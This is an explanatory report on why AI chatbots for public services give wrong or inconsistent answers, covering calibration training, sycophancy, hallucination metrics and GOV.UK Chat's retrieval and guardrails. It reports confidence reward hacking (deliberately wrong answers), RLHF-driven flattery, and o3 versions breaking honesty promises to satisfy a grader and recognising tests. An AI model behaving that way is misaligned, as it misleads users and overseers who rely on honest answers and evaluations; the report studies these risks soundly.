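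Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate the RLVR model's chance of being right. This cut the calibration error to 0.07 on the trained task, but the error was still 0.24 on the other tests. An agency that cannot retrain its model might find this method easier to adopt, though it would have to run two large models.

Small changes to such rewards can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If a developer used the Brier term alone, the model could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it occurs in practice. One scheme that allows it rewards a correct answer with 1 plus the logarithm of the stated confidence, and a wrong answer with the logarithm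 of one minus that confidence. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time then earns about −0.07 on average, but it could earn almost 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem and showed that the threshold penalties belong to the same family as RLCR. Imagine a model taking the threshold test at every value of *t*, answering whenever *t* is below its stated confidence *c*. If *w*(*t*) is the weight on each test, the total rewards for a correct and a wrong answer are

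$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), these equal 1 − (1 − *c*)² and −*c*², which are RLCR's rewards, so RLCR gives more weight to low thresholds than to high ones. A developer who worries more about confident errors can choose other weights, and Tan and colleagues describe a range of schemes that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

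Ma and colleagues object that RLCR reduces accuracy because its two aims, accuracy and calibration, require conflicting changes to the model's weights. Correct outputs tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more common also raises average confidence. But an overconfident model needs lower average confidence to become better calibrated. Ma and colleagues prove that in this case the two gradients, the directions in which each aim would shift the weights, point partly against each other. The proof holds accuracy fixed when calculating the calibration gradient, although higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. It doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible result, not how training reaches it.

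Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), splits each output into two parts. The reasoning and answer earn a reward for correctness. The stated confidence earns more the closer it comes to a target, which mixes the result for that answer with the success rate of the whole group. If five of eight answers are right and the two ingredients have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for a correct answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. Ma and colleagues report these averages over five mathematics tests, all for confidence stated in words:

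| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. RLCR had already removed most of the calibration error.

A model's stated confidence can be accurate on average and still not help an agency decide which doubtful answers to pass to staff. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models trained with RLCR or DCPO state only a handful of different confidence values, and often give right and wrong answers the same one. If most answers are marked 0.9, no cut-off can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Their method, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and calculates confidence from the relative probabilities the model assigns to them. This gives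 a continuous scale, and they report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared in mathematics and code. An agency could use it only if its supplier had trained the model this way and made the confidence value available.

None of these experiments tested questions about public services.

### Agreeable answers and leading questions

RLHF encourages a different kind of error because its reward comes from what people prefer. Developers typically fit the reward model's scores, *s*, so that

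$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose a woman asks, "I'm 72 and have $12,000 in savings, so I can't get the heating grant, can I?" Draft A politely agrees that she can't and suggests other sources of help. Draft B tells her that the limit at her age is $16,000 and that she can claim until 31 March. A rater who knows the rule will choose B. But suppose the raters don't know it, and 60% choose A because it sounds sympathetic and fits what she said. The reward model then learns to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and reinforcement learning makes replies like A more common.

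Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Fluent writing can also mislead raters who don't check the facts, because a complete and confident letter looks better than one that admits a gap. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more flattering. The company later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

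RLHF does some harm, but Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Its effect on a particular subject probably depends on whether the raters could recognise a wrong answer, and few people can recognise one about the savings rules of a local grant.

People often ask a benefits office leading questions, because they have heard something from a neighbor or hope for a particular answer. "I can still claim in April, can't I?" can prompt a false yes from a tool, as the 72-year-old's question can prompt a false no. Officials can also lead a tool by asking it to "explain why this claim should be refused" instead of asking whether it should be. An agency can check for sycophancy by asking each test question three times with the same facts, once neutrally and once leaning towards each answer, and checking that the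 substance of the answer stays the same.

### Models that follow the grader

A model may also learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, nobody can tell such a model from one that follows the developer's intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

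They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Each figure below is based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

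The late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. In 14 programming tests that varied harmless details of coding style, the later versions again followed the grader more on average, although the size of the trend differed between tests. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, increasing the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model.

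These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. The experiments also deliberately put the grader and the developer in conflict. They show that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency without anyone intending it, but they don't measure how often any deployed tool is dishonest.

The finding matters for the acceptance tests a public body runs before putting a tool into service. If a model can recognise the test and infer how the agency will mark it, a high score may not predict its behaviour with ordinary users. Hiding a trap in the test may not help. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Open-rubric tests, which disclose the scoring to the model, are also limited. They measure whether a model can adjust to a stated penalty, but it may still guess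 when nobody states one.

An agency can reduce the risk by writing test questions that look like real messages, leaving out marking instructions, and withholding some of the questions from the supplier. It should also have staff check a random sample of live answers against the rules, because people act on those answers.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced all three, which date from spring 2026. The website also lists an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5. That model's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 143%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions.

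The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and gave no full answer to about 6%. It gave about 65 wrong answers for every 100 correct ones.

Other tests calculate scores as a share of all questions, or only of those the model tried to answer. The *Nature* article's results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how much this choice matters. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%.

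| Wrong answers divided by | What the rate measures | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | How often someone who asks gets a wrong answer | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions answered | How often an answer is wrong, once given | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Responses that were not correct | How often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining | 24.8% | 96.7% |

The last rate can mislead a buyer who takes it for the risk to the public. A tool that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets nine wrong and abstains on one has a rate of 90%. A tool that answers 10 correctly, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%, yet it gives the public five times as many wrong answers. Tests of longer texts may count claims instead. If every letter contains 20 claims and one of them is false, 5% of claims are wrong but every letter contains an error. Agencies should therefore ask suppliers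 for the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and work out the rates themselves.

Neither benchmark predicts how a government tool will perform. Both use difficult general-knowledge questions, and SimpleQA tested the models without giving them documents to read.

### What reinforcement learning improves

Developers use reinforcement learning despite these problems because it makes models much more capable. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on questions that required combining several paragraphs rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Ma and colleagues saw a rise from 22.8% to 32.0% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Reasoning step by step also corrects some simple mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, which had reinforcement learning for reasoning, spelled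 out the word and correctly counted one. Checking whether a claim arrived within 30 days also requires careful step-by-step work.

Training can also reward the use of tools. If a model searches for the current savings limit and then answers correctly, the reward makes both the search and the answer more likely next time. This could help with rules that changed after the training text ended, if the reward depends on getting the current figure.

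Models can also learn to follow instructions about when to answer. When GPT-5-mini was not told how it would be scored, it abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but the share of questions it got wrong rose to 76.7%.

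## Why the same question can get different answers

The day after America.gov's launch, some users got an answer about the 2020 election and others got a refusal. Answers can differ by chance, or because the load on the supplier's computers, the user's wording, the documents a search finds or the model itself has changed between requests. A correct answer in a test therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the next person who asks.

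### Random choice and temperature

A program usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Operators can adjust how random the choice is with a setting called temperature, *T*, which turns each probability *p* into

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a tool is telling the 72-year-old woman the savings limit for the heating grant. For simplicity, assume each amount is one token. The model assigns a 90% probability to the correct limit and 10% to the limit for younger people.

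| Temperature | "$16,000" (correct) | "$10,000" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. That makes answers more alike, but if the wrong limit were more probable than the right one, the tool would give the wrong limit every time.

One different token can also change everything after it, because the model bases each new token on the text it has already written. An answer that happens to begin with "No" will probably go on to explain why she doesn't qualify.

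### Rounding on shared computers

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

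Suppliers process many users' requests together in batches to use their chips more efficiently. The software may split up its sums differently for a batch of 8 than for a batch of 64, so the model can calculate slightly different probabilities for the next token when the same question is asked at a busy hour and a quiet one. This matters only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, but a long case summary involves hundreds of token choices, and one different choice can change the rest of the text.

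### Wording, earlier messages and retrieved pages

Citizens rarely ask the same question in identical words. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as highly sensitive to phrasing, criticises tests that use a single wording, and offers a method for estimating how many rewordings a test needs.

Earlier messages are part of the model's input too. If the woman has just asked about her 66-year-old brother, the tool may apply his age to her own question. This is a good reason to follow GOV.UK Chat's advice to clear old messages.

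In a tool with retrieval, the wording also affects which documents the model receives. "Heating grant" and "help with my gas bill" may lead to different pages. The same question can also return different pages as new documents are added. If the system passes on only the five closest matches, a new press release can push the page with the over-70 limit into sixth place, so the model doesn't receive it. However, answers should change when the rules do, so a test that counts every change as a fault would penalise a tool for being up to date.

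### When the supplier replaces the model

Google DeepMind researchers ran into this problem while building a test of simple tasks, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions in summer 2026. Before they began the final evaluation, Google had retired that model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Of the 18 models they evaluated, 16 were released after they finished collecting questions in July.

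A newer model is often better on average. On this test, Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of single attempts right, compared with 85.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. But a tool can improve from 95 to 97 correct answers out of 100 while getting two questions wrong that it used to get right, and the agency may already have told its staff that they could rely on those two answers.

Changing how much a model reasons before it answers can have a similar effect. Many models have a setting for this, and lower effort is usually cheaper. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on single attempts fell from 95.6% at high effort to 90.9% at low effort.

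### How small error rates add up

If a tool is right with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it is right *n* times running with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = p^n$$

A tool that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of giving 100 correct answers in a row. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to be right about 99.99% of the time.

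Errors are not independent when they share a cause. For example, a tool with 99% average accuracy may answer 99% of questions correctly every time, even when each is asked 100 times, and the rest incorrectly every time. An outdated page in the search index also causes a tool to get the same questions wrong repeatedly.

In one experiment, ChatGPT's answers to repeated questions matched far more often than the formula predicts. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times* reports that ChatGPT judged statements correctly 80% of the time in 2025. If each attempt had independently had an 80% chance of being correct, all ten verdicts would have matched on only about 11% of statements. The researchers found consistent results in about 73% of cases, though some of those were presumably consistently wrong.

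Average accuracy still overstates how often a user can rely on a single attempt. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a gap of up to 17.8 percentage points on programming tasks, with the largest gap for systems of middling performance. This may be because the gap over two tries is *p* − *p*², where *p* is the chance of a correct answer on each try. The gap is 25 points when *p* is 50% but only about 1 point when *p* is 99%.

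### Repeated attempts at easy tasks

*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, measures repeated success directly. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout but test the same skill. The tasks include sorting lists, following formatting rules and counting objects in pictures. At least three out of four people solved each original, typically in about a minute.

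Every model attempted each prompt six times, without tools or documents. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often four tries at one prompt would all succeed, and how often all 16 tries across a family would. The "mixed results" column below is their estimate of how often at least one of four tries would succeed, minus their estimate of how often all four would.

| Model | One try right | Four tries at one prompt all right | Mixed results in four tries | All 16 tries in a family right |
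|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 75.8% | 15.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 25.6% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra attempts the same prompt several times, it almost always succeeds every time or fails every time. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, succeeds on some attempts and fails on others for about a quarter of prompts. An agency that picks a small model to save money may therefore get much less consistent results.

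Related prompts behave more like independent tries. If they were fully independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's four-try rate of 93.8% would give a rate of 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, across four prompts, which is close to the measured 80.5%. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, so passing one version of a question is limited evidence that a model will pass another.

These figures probably exaggerate the errors a benefits office would see. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development, and errors in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 tries right between 83% and 97% of the time. However, none of the tasks required a model to know a local rule.

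### Ten weeks of daily questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They hand-scored repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects that included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

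The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A consistency score alone would not reveal either mistake if a chatbot repeated it every day.

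Even a chatbot with an independent 99% chance of being right each day has only about a 49% chance of being right on all 70 days of a ten-week test. Asking once a day also doesn't show why an answer changed. Asking ten times within an hour would help, because differences between those answers mostly come from random choice and rounding, while a lasting change from one day to the next points to new documents or a new model.

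### Equal treatment

If two people in the same situation ask about the heating grant, and each independently has a chance *p* of getting a correct answer, the chance that exactly one of them gets a correct answer is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 9.5% for a tool that is right 95% of the time and about 2% for one that is right 99% of the time. Elena Simperl, research director at the ODI (Open Data Institute), has called for work on the "high levels of inconsistency" in current systems before citizens rely on them for information about public services.

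Errors that depend on wording may fall mostly on people who don't know the official terms or who write in a second language, whereas random errors give everyone the same risk. In one family of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, the 18 models failed one variant in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three variants combined in 11 of 324. If one wording of a benefits question caused errors that often, most people who used it would get a wrong answer, and asking again in the same words would rarely help.

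Human officials vary too, as researchers found among adjudicators in Colorado, so tools should not be held to a standard of perfect consistency. Even on the 136 easy original questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, all four people were right on only 86 (63%). That figure reflects differences between people working without calculators, while the figures for models come from repeated attempts by one system.

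Variation between officials and variation in a model's answers call for different checks. A supervisor can ask two officials why they decided similar cases differently, and a claimant can challenge their reasons. A model's explanation is less useful for this because it may not describe what produced the answer. But an agency can give a model the same case 100 times and count how often it gives each answer, which it can't do with an official who remembers the case.

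### Remedies and their costs

An agency can ask its supplier for a fixed model version, so that the model changes only when the agency agrees. It also needs to fix the instructions, search settings and reasoning effort, since changing any of these can change the answers. The agency then misses improvements in newer versions, and the supplier will eventually retire the old one. If the agency downloads an open model, it can keep using that version, but it has to run and secure the model itself.

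Batch-invariant computation removes the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Identical input then gives identical output, provided the temperature is zero and the model, software and hardware are the same. Batch-invariant computation is usually slower because the software cannot choose the fastest method for each batch. It would probably help investigators most, because they could reproduce a disputed answer if the agency had logged the full input. Two citizens who word the same question differently may still get different answers.

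Cached answers address that problem more directly. Staff approve one answer to a common question, and the tool gives it to everyone who asks. If 100 people ask and each answer has a 99% chance of being right, the expected number of wrong answers is one with or without caching. Independent answers have a 63% chance of misleading at least one person, while a cached answer has a 1% chance of misleading all 100. But staff can check the cached answer before anyone sees it and correct it in one place. They must also replace it when the rule changes. The tool may also match a question to the wrong stored answer, since a search program can rate "I am 72" and "I am 62" as almost identical when they need different answers about the grant.

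Before each upgrade, an agency can run a regression test, in which it puts the same questions to the old and new versions and checks whether any answers have become worse. The agency needs to run the test more than once. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) found that in 10 of 12 comparisons, a single run ranked at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

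Finding an occasional error on a particular question takes many tries. If a tool gets a question wrong 10% of the time, five tries will all come out right 59% of the time, and it takes 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. A test of 300 questions would then need 8,700 answers for each version of the tool, and a person or program would have to mark them all. An agency could save the repeated runs for questions where an error would make someone lose money or a right to appeal.

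Very high reliability is even harder to demonstrate. If errors are independent, 299 tries without a mistake are enough to show with 95% confidence that a tool is right at least 99% of the time. For 99.9% the number is 2,995, and for 99.999% it is about 300,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, calls the computing needed for such estimates prohibitive. An agency would also have to repeat the testing for each new version of the model.

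## Public-facing assistants that answer from official guidance

An agency can test a model repeatedly to measure how often it gets the agency's rules wrong. It can also supply the model with the relevant official text instead of relying on what the model learned in training. GOV.UK Chat does this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), answering questions from the British government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the tool and has published an unusual amount about how it works.

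The first prototype of GOV.UK Chat dates from July 2023, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Public pilots followed on the GOV.UK website in 2024 and in the GOV.UK app in October 2025. GDS opened the tool to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions.

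### Preparing the pages

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GOV.UK Chat searches only about 100,000 of them, according to the transparency record that DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, published in October 2025. A filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with some that don't suit a chatbot, so it can also remove a page that answers a user's question. The tool does not search external sites either, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. It therefore cannot find details of a heating grant that a council publishes only on its own website.

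Software then splits the pages into about 700,000 chunks. According to the code documentation, *govuk-chat*, a chunk is usually a heading and the text under it. GDS found in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the earliest version, which worked with whole pages, could not answer some questions because the page was too long.

Smaller chunks solve that problem but can separate a rule from its exceptions. Suppose the page on the hypothetical heating grant has one heading for the $10,000 savings limit, another for the $16,000 limit for people aged 70 or over, and a third for the 31 March deadline. Each section becomes a separate chunk, and a search may find one without the others. GDS keeps the headings attached to each chunk, so a chunk containing "the limit is $16,000" also includes the words "if you are 70 or over".

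When a department publishes a page, the software takes it from a queue, splits it into chunks and adds them to the search index, as the developers' note *Suitability of using Search API v2 for retrieval* describes. Updated pages go through the same queue, so a new savings limit, for example, can reach the tool without anyone retraining the model. But the old limit stays in the index if it also appears on a page that nobody has updated.

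### Checking and sorting the question

The system first looks for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and 16-digit card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and informs the user. A name or an account of an illness has no such pattern, so this check will miss it.

A language model then checks whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into producing something inappropriate or harmful. It returns only "pass" or "fail", according to the developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

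In the next step, question routing, the model classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer, and picks one of a fixed set of responses. If the message is ambiguous, the tool can ask the user to clarify it. GDS added this after the website pilot, where some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question.

These categories overlap. "Can I claim the grant with $12,000 in savings?" is a question about the rules. "Should I claim now or wait?" sounds like a request for advice, but the published deadline may answer it. If the router treats it as advice, the user may not get an answer that the guidance contains.

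### Finding the right passages

Amazon's Titan, a model made for this purpose, turns the question and every chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A common way to compare two lists, *q* for the question and *d* for the chunk, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

If *q* is (0.6, 0.8) and *d* is (0.8, 0.6), both have a length of 1 and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real lists contain many more numbers. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1, so a search for "help with my gas bill" can find a page about a heating grant even though the two share no important words.

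A passage on the right subject may not apply to the person asking. Passages on the savings limits for people under and over 70 would get similar scores, and so would passages on this year's limit and last year's. GDS therefore re-ranks the results. Its staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave more weight to those likely to be current and relevant. GDS has not published the weights, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how re-ranking might work when the 72-year-old woman asks, "Can I get the grant?"

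| Chunk | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance: general savings limit | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Guidance: limit from age 70 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Guidance: a different fuel discount | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Guidance: claim by 31 March | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 2024 news story with the old limit | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

If the system passes on the top three chunks, re-ranking has removed the old news story, which had the highest similarity, but the deadline is missing too. The woman asked whether she could get the grant, not when to claim it, so a passage about dates does not closely resemble her question. The model can then write an answer that is correct and fully supported by its sources, and she may still claim too late. Passing on more chunks would make this less likely but would also give the model more rules that don't apply to her.

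### Writing the answer

In the version that DSIT's record describes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 receives the chosen chunks and writes the answer. Its instructions tell it to use only the GOV.UK text and to cite what it uses. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the tool gives a partial answer and points to the closest page. The instructions also ask the model to ignore its training data, but they cannot guarantee that it will, because what it learned in training is still in its weights.

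Giving the model the text, or "grounding" it, reduces invention because the model can copy an amount instead of guessing it. How much this helps with omissions is easier to see with two measures that GDS uses in its automated tests:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct facts in the answer}}{\text{all facts in the answer}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{needed facts in the answer}}{\text{all needed facts}}$$

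Suppose an ideal reply to the woman contains three facts: she qualifies, the limit at her age is $16,000, and she must claim by 31 March. An answer with only the first two has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. Checking every statement against the retrieved text would catch an invented form but not the missing deadline, because there is no statement about it to check.

Grounding also does not ensure that the model applies the right rule. Suppose an assistant tells a woman over 70, "The limit is $10,000 and you have $12,000, so you do not qualify." The rule is real and comes from a real page, but the conclusion is wrong because that limit does not apply to people her age.

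### Guardrails and their limits

Before the user sees an answer, a separate call to a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules. A result of "True | 3, 4" means the answer broke rules 3 and 4. The developers give personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of forbidden content, so an answer that misstates a tax rule in neutral language would probably pass.

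GDS introduced this check after testers trying to break the system found problems that the developers did not think better instructions could solve. *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers' record of the decision, compares a separate model call for each rule with a single call for all of them. Separate calls make it clearer which rule an answer broke, but they cost more and take longer. The developers chose a single call for the first pilot, although the long, complex instructions it requires are more likely to fail. They also considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but settled on one general message.

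Checking the finished answer also slows the tool down. In testing, people liked seeing the first part of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. GDS would have to redesign some guardrails to offer that, because text is hard to take back once it has appeared on the screen.

The guardrails blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts recorded in the two pilots, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Even if those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.6%. The count would also miss any successful attempt that nobody noticed. DSIT acknowledges in its record that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

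GDS does not report how many ordinary questions the guardrails blocked by mistake. The pilots received 26,508 questions, and if each of the 508 jailbreak attempts was one question, the other 26,000 were legitimate. Wrongly blocking 1% of those would have turned away 260 questions, about half the number of jailbreak attempts.

An operator can also use guardrails to block whole subjects. America.gov draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the tool stopped answering questions about past elections but afterwards still contradicted some of President Trump's other claims. Someone who gets no answer often can't tell whether the guidance doesn't cover the question, the search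 has failed or the operator has blocked the subject.

### What the pilots measured

GDS tests each version of GOV.UK Chat against six criteria. Answers should stick to the retrieved text (groundedness), be factually correct (factual accuracy) and include all necessary details (factual completeness). The tool should address the question or correctly decline to answer it (relevance and answer rate), perform consistently (reliability) and avoid inappropriate content (reputational safety).

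| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The tool now answers 88% of the questions that government guidance covers, and takes 10.7 seconds on average. In the app survey, 33 of the 45 respondents (73%) found it useful and 29 (64%) were satisfied. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by more than ten points.

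Assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. An answer that covers only part of a question can therefore count as inaccurate, and GDS writes that this is often why answers are rated inaccurate. Subject experts did some of the scoring and automated tools did the rest, partly by having one language model mark another's answers. GDS does not say how many answers each scored or how often they agreed.

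If the 90% accuracy figure comes from the 1,338 in-scope questions that GDS reviewed in the app pilot, and those were a random sample, its margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how much accuracy varies by topic and how serious the errors are. GDS publishes no breakdown by topic, so accuracy could be 97% for driving licences and 75% for tax. It also does not separate answers that left out a minor detail from those that could cost someone money. Reliability is one of the six criteria, but there is no figure for how often the tool gives the same correct answer when asked a question twice.

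The rise from 76% to 90% is also hard to interpret. GDS credits its data scientists and better models, but does not say whether both figures come from the same questions. It says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, without naming them or giving their scores. In a House of Lords answer in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said that GDS assesses the tool partly through "independent evaluation", but did not identify the evaluators or give their results.

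### What 90% means at volume

The table combines the accuracy and answer rates to estimate roughly what happens to the people who ask. It assumes that every question is in scope and that the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions the tool answers. The middle column uses the number of questions from the weeks before the official launch. The last column uses figures from the government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, which mentions call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day and research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions.

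| Result | Per 1,000 questions | First 15,000 questions | 50,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 792 | 11,880 | 39,600 |
| Inaccurate answer | 88 | 1,320 | 4,400 |
| No answer | 120 | 1,800 | 6,000 |

About 79% of people with an in-scope question would get an accurate answer. The figures for the first 15,000 questions are probably too high, because some of those questions will have been out of scope. Many of the inaccurate answers would be incomplete rather than false.

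Users of the app pilot asked about four questions each on average. If each answer had a 90% chance of being accurate and errors were independent, the chance that all four answers were accurate would be 66% (0.9⁴).

GDS has not published a comparison with the telephone line using the same questions, so it is unclear whether 4,400 inaccurate answers a day would be an improvement.

The launch announcement describes the answers as "clear, reliable", but the app warns users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. Some users may ignore this warning, since GDS found in the 2023 experiment that some dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

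### The tax charity's test

In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity, tested the chatbot with a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers, giving examples of the errors that an average does not show.

The chatbot correctly answered the simplest question, which was whether £5,000 of bank interest meant having to complete a tax return. It said that this was below the £10,000 limit for savings income, but that there might be other reasons to complete a return. It also explained how the tax office collects the tax without one.

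When testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, the chatbot wrongly said it would not. The law generally treats a gift like this as a sale at market value. Suppose a man bought a house for £180,000 and gives it to his sister when it is worth £280,000. He receives nothing, but for tax purposes he has made a gain of £100,000. He may owe tax on that gain unless an exception applies, for instance because the house was always his main home.

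LITRG does not say what caused the error. British law exempts most gifts between spouses, so the model may have applied that exemption to a sister. The search may also have failed to find the passage on market value. GDS could find out, because it stores questions and answers for 12 months and can check which passages the model received. If the model did not receive the passage, GDS would need a better search or a clearer page. If the model received it and still answered wrongly, GDS would need better instructions or a better model. GDS has ruled out fixes for particular questions, because every change has to work across all the guidance.

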